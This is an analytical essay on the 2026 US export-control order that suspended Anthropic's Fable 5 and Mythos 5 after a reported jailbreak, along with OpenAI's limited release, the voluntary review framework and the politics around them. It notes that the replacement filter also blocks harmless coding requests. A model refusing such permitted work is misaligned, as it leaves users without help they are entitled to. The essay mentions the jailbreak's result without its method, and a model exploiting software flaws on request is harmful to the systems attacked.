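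The two sides disagree about what happened just before the order. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). A person close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to take the model down, and Anthropic left it up until the order arrived.

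That request had no legal force, and officials accused Anthropic of recklessness, not of breaking a rule. When the Commerce Department imposed a new licence requirement, Anthropic complied that night. Anthropic was non-compliant only if Sacks's account is right, and then only in the sense that a domestic developer refused its government's conditions.

### The legal basis for the order

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that a particular export needs a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

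The letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets the agency require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that this risk was also the stated reason for the order.

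The order went much further than that reason required, covering Canadians and Japanese as well as Russians. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, another former adviser to Trump, called the move "baffling", and points to the administration's willingness to loosen other export controls. An engineer in Toronto could not use Fable 5 that June, even though a Chinese company could apply to buy H200s under case-by-case review.

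It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer, not the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with the rules for ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code can count as an export, but giving them the compiled program does not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The Commerce Department could reply that foreign laboratories can distil a model through its answers, which Anthropic itself has often complained about. But compiled programs are exempt even though source code can be partly reconstructed from them, so the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answer an export either.

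Members of Congress also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 statute requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (Sadden).

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful. That uncertainty favours the government in any future dispute, because a developer can lose weeks of sales before a judge hears the case.

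### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he let a list of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models.

Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) describes the terms in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

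Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and a "significant" share of compute for government testing and research. These commitments may matter more than the lost weeks, because they also affect Anthropic's later models.

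It is hard to judge how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the body that makes such evaluations. Both accounts could be true if officials were worried about more than this one jailbreak, but outsiders can't check that without seeing the evaluation.

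### OpenAI's limited release and the voluntary framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but instead gave it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested the limited release. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July the administration reportedly gave OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch.

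The June executive order was supposed to make such arrangements voluntary. It lets a developer give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order also says it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

Sacks had warned that this disclaimer might not hold. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Trump postponed signing the order in May after a call from Sacks, who reportedly passed on industry concerns that voluntary review could turn into licensing. Three weeks later, Sacks was publicly defending the action against Anthropic.

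Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the result is licensing in practice. He concedes that no single step created such a system. But the government forced one developer to withdraw its models, a competitor then limited its own launch at the government's request, and officials later told that competitor it could go ahead. A developer that wants to avoid an order now has good reason to ask for permission first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day OpenAI limited its release.

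The White House rejects this description. An official told CNBC, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. But two other people told CNBC that the administration now decides which organisations get early access, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI used to make themselves. Another official had told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration.

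Kessler's testimony also supports Conner, because it describes a penalty for staying out that makes the voluntary scheme largely compulsory in practice. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory take part, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the order's process.

The framework still lacks much of what a normal licensing system offers a company, such as published criteria and a formal way to appeal. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could share those models with foreign governments. A developer may therefore have to satisfy officials without knowing what they require.

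### What the delays cost

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Licence requirement | Informal request |
| Restriction began | 12 June, three days after release | 26 June, the planned launch date |
| Government allowed general access | 30 June | 8 July, reportedly |
| Delay for the general public | 19 days | At least 12 days |

These delays are easier to measure than those from grid queues or chip controls, because Fable 5 was already on sale and OpenAI had planned an open launch. They were also short. At the usual pace of progress, Epoch AI's capabilities index rises by less than one point in 19 days, and Anthropic still set the November record.

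The order may have slowed Anthropic's research as well as its sales. Anthropic's foreign employees could not use Mythos 5 for two weeks, although they could use older models and the company could keep training new ones. How much work they lost isn't known.

There is also no good public data on whether competitors gained users. Anthropic's customers could switch to its Opus 4.8, and business customers might have had to check contracts and data rules before moving to another company. OpenAI would have been the most obvious beneficiary, but the government limited GPT-5.6 before OpenAI could sell it widely. An unrestricted launch on 26 June would have given OpenAI five days to sell its newest model while Fable 5 was offline.

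RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warned that limits on American releases could help Chinese developers. If reviews stay within 30 days, however, the seven-month American lead in public models would shrink by at most one month. Each release would be delayed by up to a month, but the delays would not add up as long as the developer kept training new models. The lead could shrink by less than a month, because Chinese laboratories would also have to wait longer to distil each new model.

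### The Pentagon's use of purchasing power

Anthropic had already clashed with the government as a supplier when it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred contractors from using Anthropic's AI in their work for the military. The conflict began in February 2026 and was before two federal courts in April, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The administration was still defending the designation in court in August.

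This is a clearer case of a domestic developer refusing a government's conditions, since Anthropic openly rejected them. The designation affected a smaller market than the June order did, because Anthropic could still sell to everyone else. But in this case a competitor did gain business. OpenAI signed its own contract to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress, though that doesn't mean OpenAI developed its next model any sooner.

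Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute was connected to the June export controls. No public evidence disproves this, but Anthropic's critics in the administration understandably had little patience with the company by then. One official told Axios that everybody had said Anthropic was "a bad actor".

### Do favours follow political alignment?

Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, argues that approvals and tariff exemptions reward companies that align themselves with the administration. This is hard to rule out when decisions are secret. Reuters reports that critics called the government's choice of "trusted" organisations unfair and opaque. Conner describes a hypothetical case in which a president holds back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor, perhaps one in which his family has invested.

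The two releases in June don't fit the argument very well. OpenAI had much better relations with the administration than Anthropic, yet it also had to limit its launch. Fable 5 was back on general sale a week before GPT-5.6 reportedly got its go-ahead. Timing alone may explain why the government treated the two companies differently. OpenAI showed officials its model and held back the launch, while Anthropic's model was already public when Amazon reported the jailbreak.

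Other favours have several possible explanations. The Justice Department may have tried to end the lawsuit over xAI's turbines to reward the political loyalty of Elon Musk, who had spent heavily on Trump's 2024 campaign. But the department cited the Pentagon's use of xAI's chatbot, so the company's willingness to supply the military could also explain the favour. Nvidia may have won its H200 sales to China through Jensen Huang's lobbying or by giving the government a share of the revenue.

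The January tariff exemptions do little to support the argument, because they depend on a data centre's size and a chip's use. A large data centre built for Anthropic qualifies on the same terms as one built for OpenAI. Lutnick's proposed import quotas would be easier to use as political rewards, since officials would have to judge whether each company had promised enough American production.

Companies may still act as if alignment with the White House matters. Someone familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" after it. If so, the government can get what it wants without issuing another order, and there will be few new cases showing how it treats developers that refuse.

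### Speed and accountability

The main argument for giving officials this much discretion is that a dangerous model can spread faster than a government can write a rule. The Commerce Department acted a day after Jassy's call, in contrast to the slow investigation of Megaspeed. Security experts told Reuters that models like Mythos could greatly speed up attacks on banks and other organisations with old computer systems. If the jailbreak had unlocked all of those abilities, even a week's delay might have led to serious harm.

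But the speed also made mistakes more likely. The order cut off American organisations using Mythos 5 to defend their systems, and the government took two weeks to restore access for some of them. If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get from older models. A few days of technical checks could have shown this before hundreds of millions of people lost access.

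The government's critics mostly accept that it needs some power of this kind. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Conner thinks the order may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a law could still let the government issue an order within a day, but the government would then have to show its evidence.
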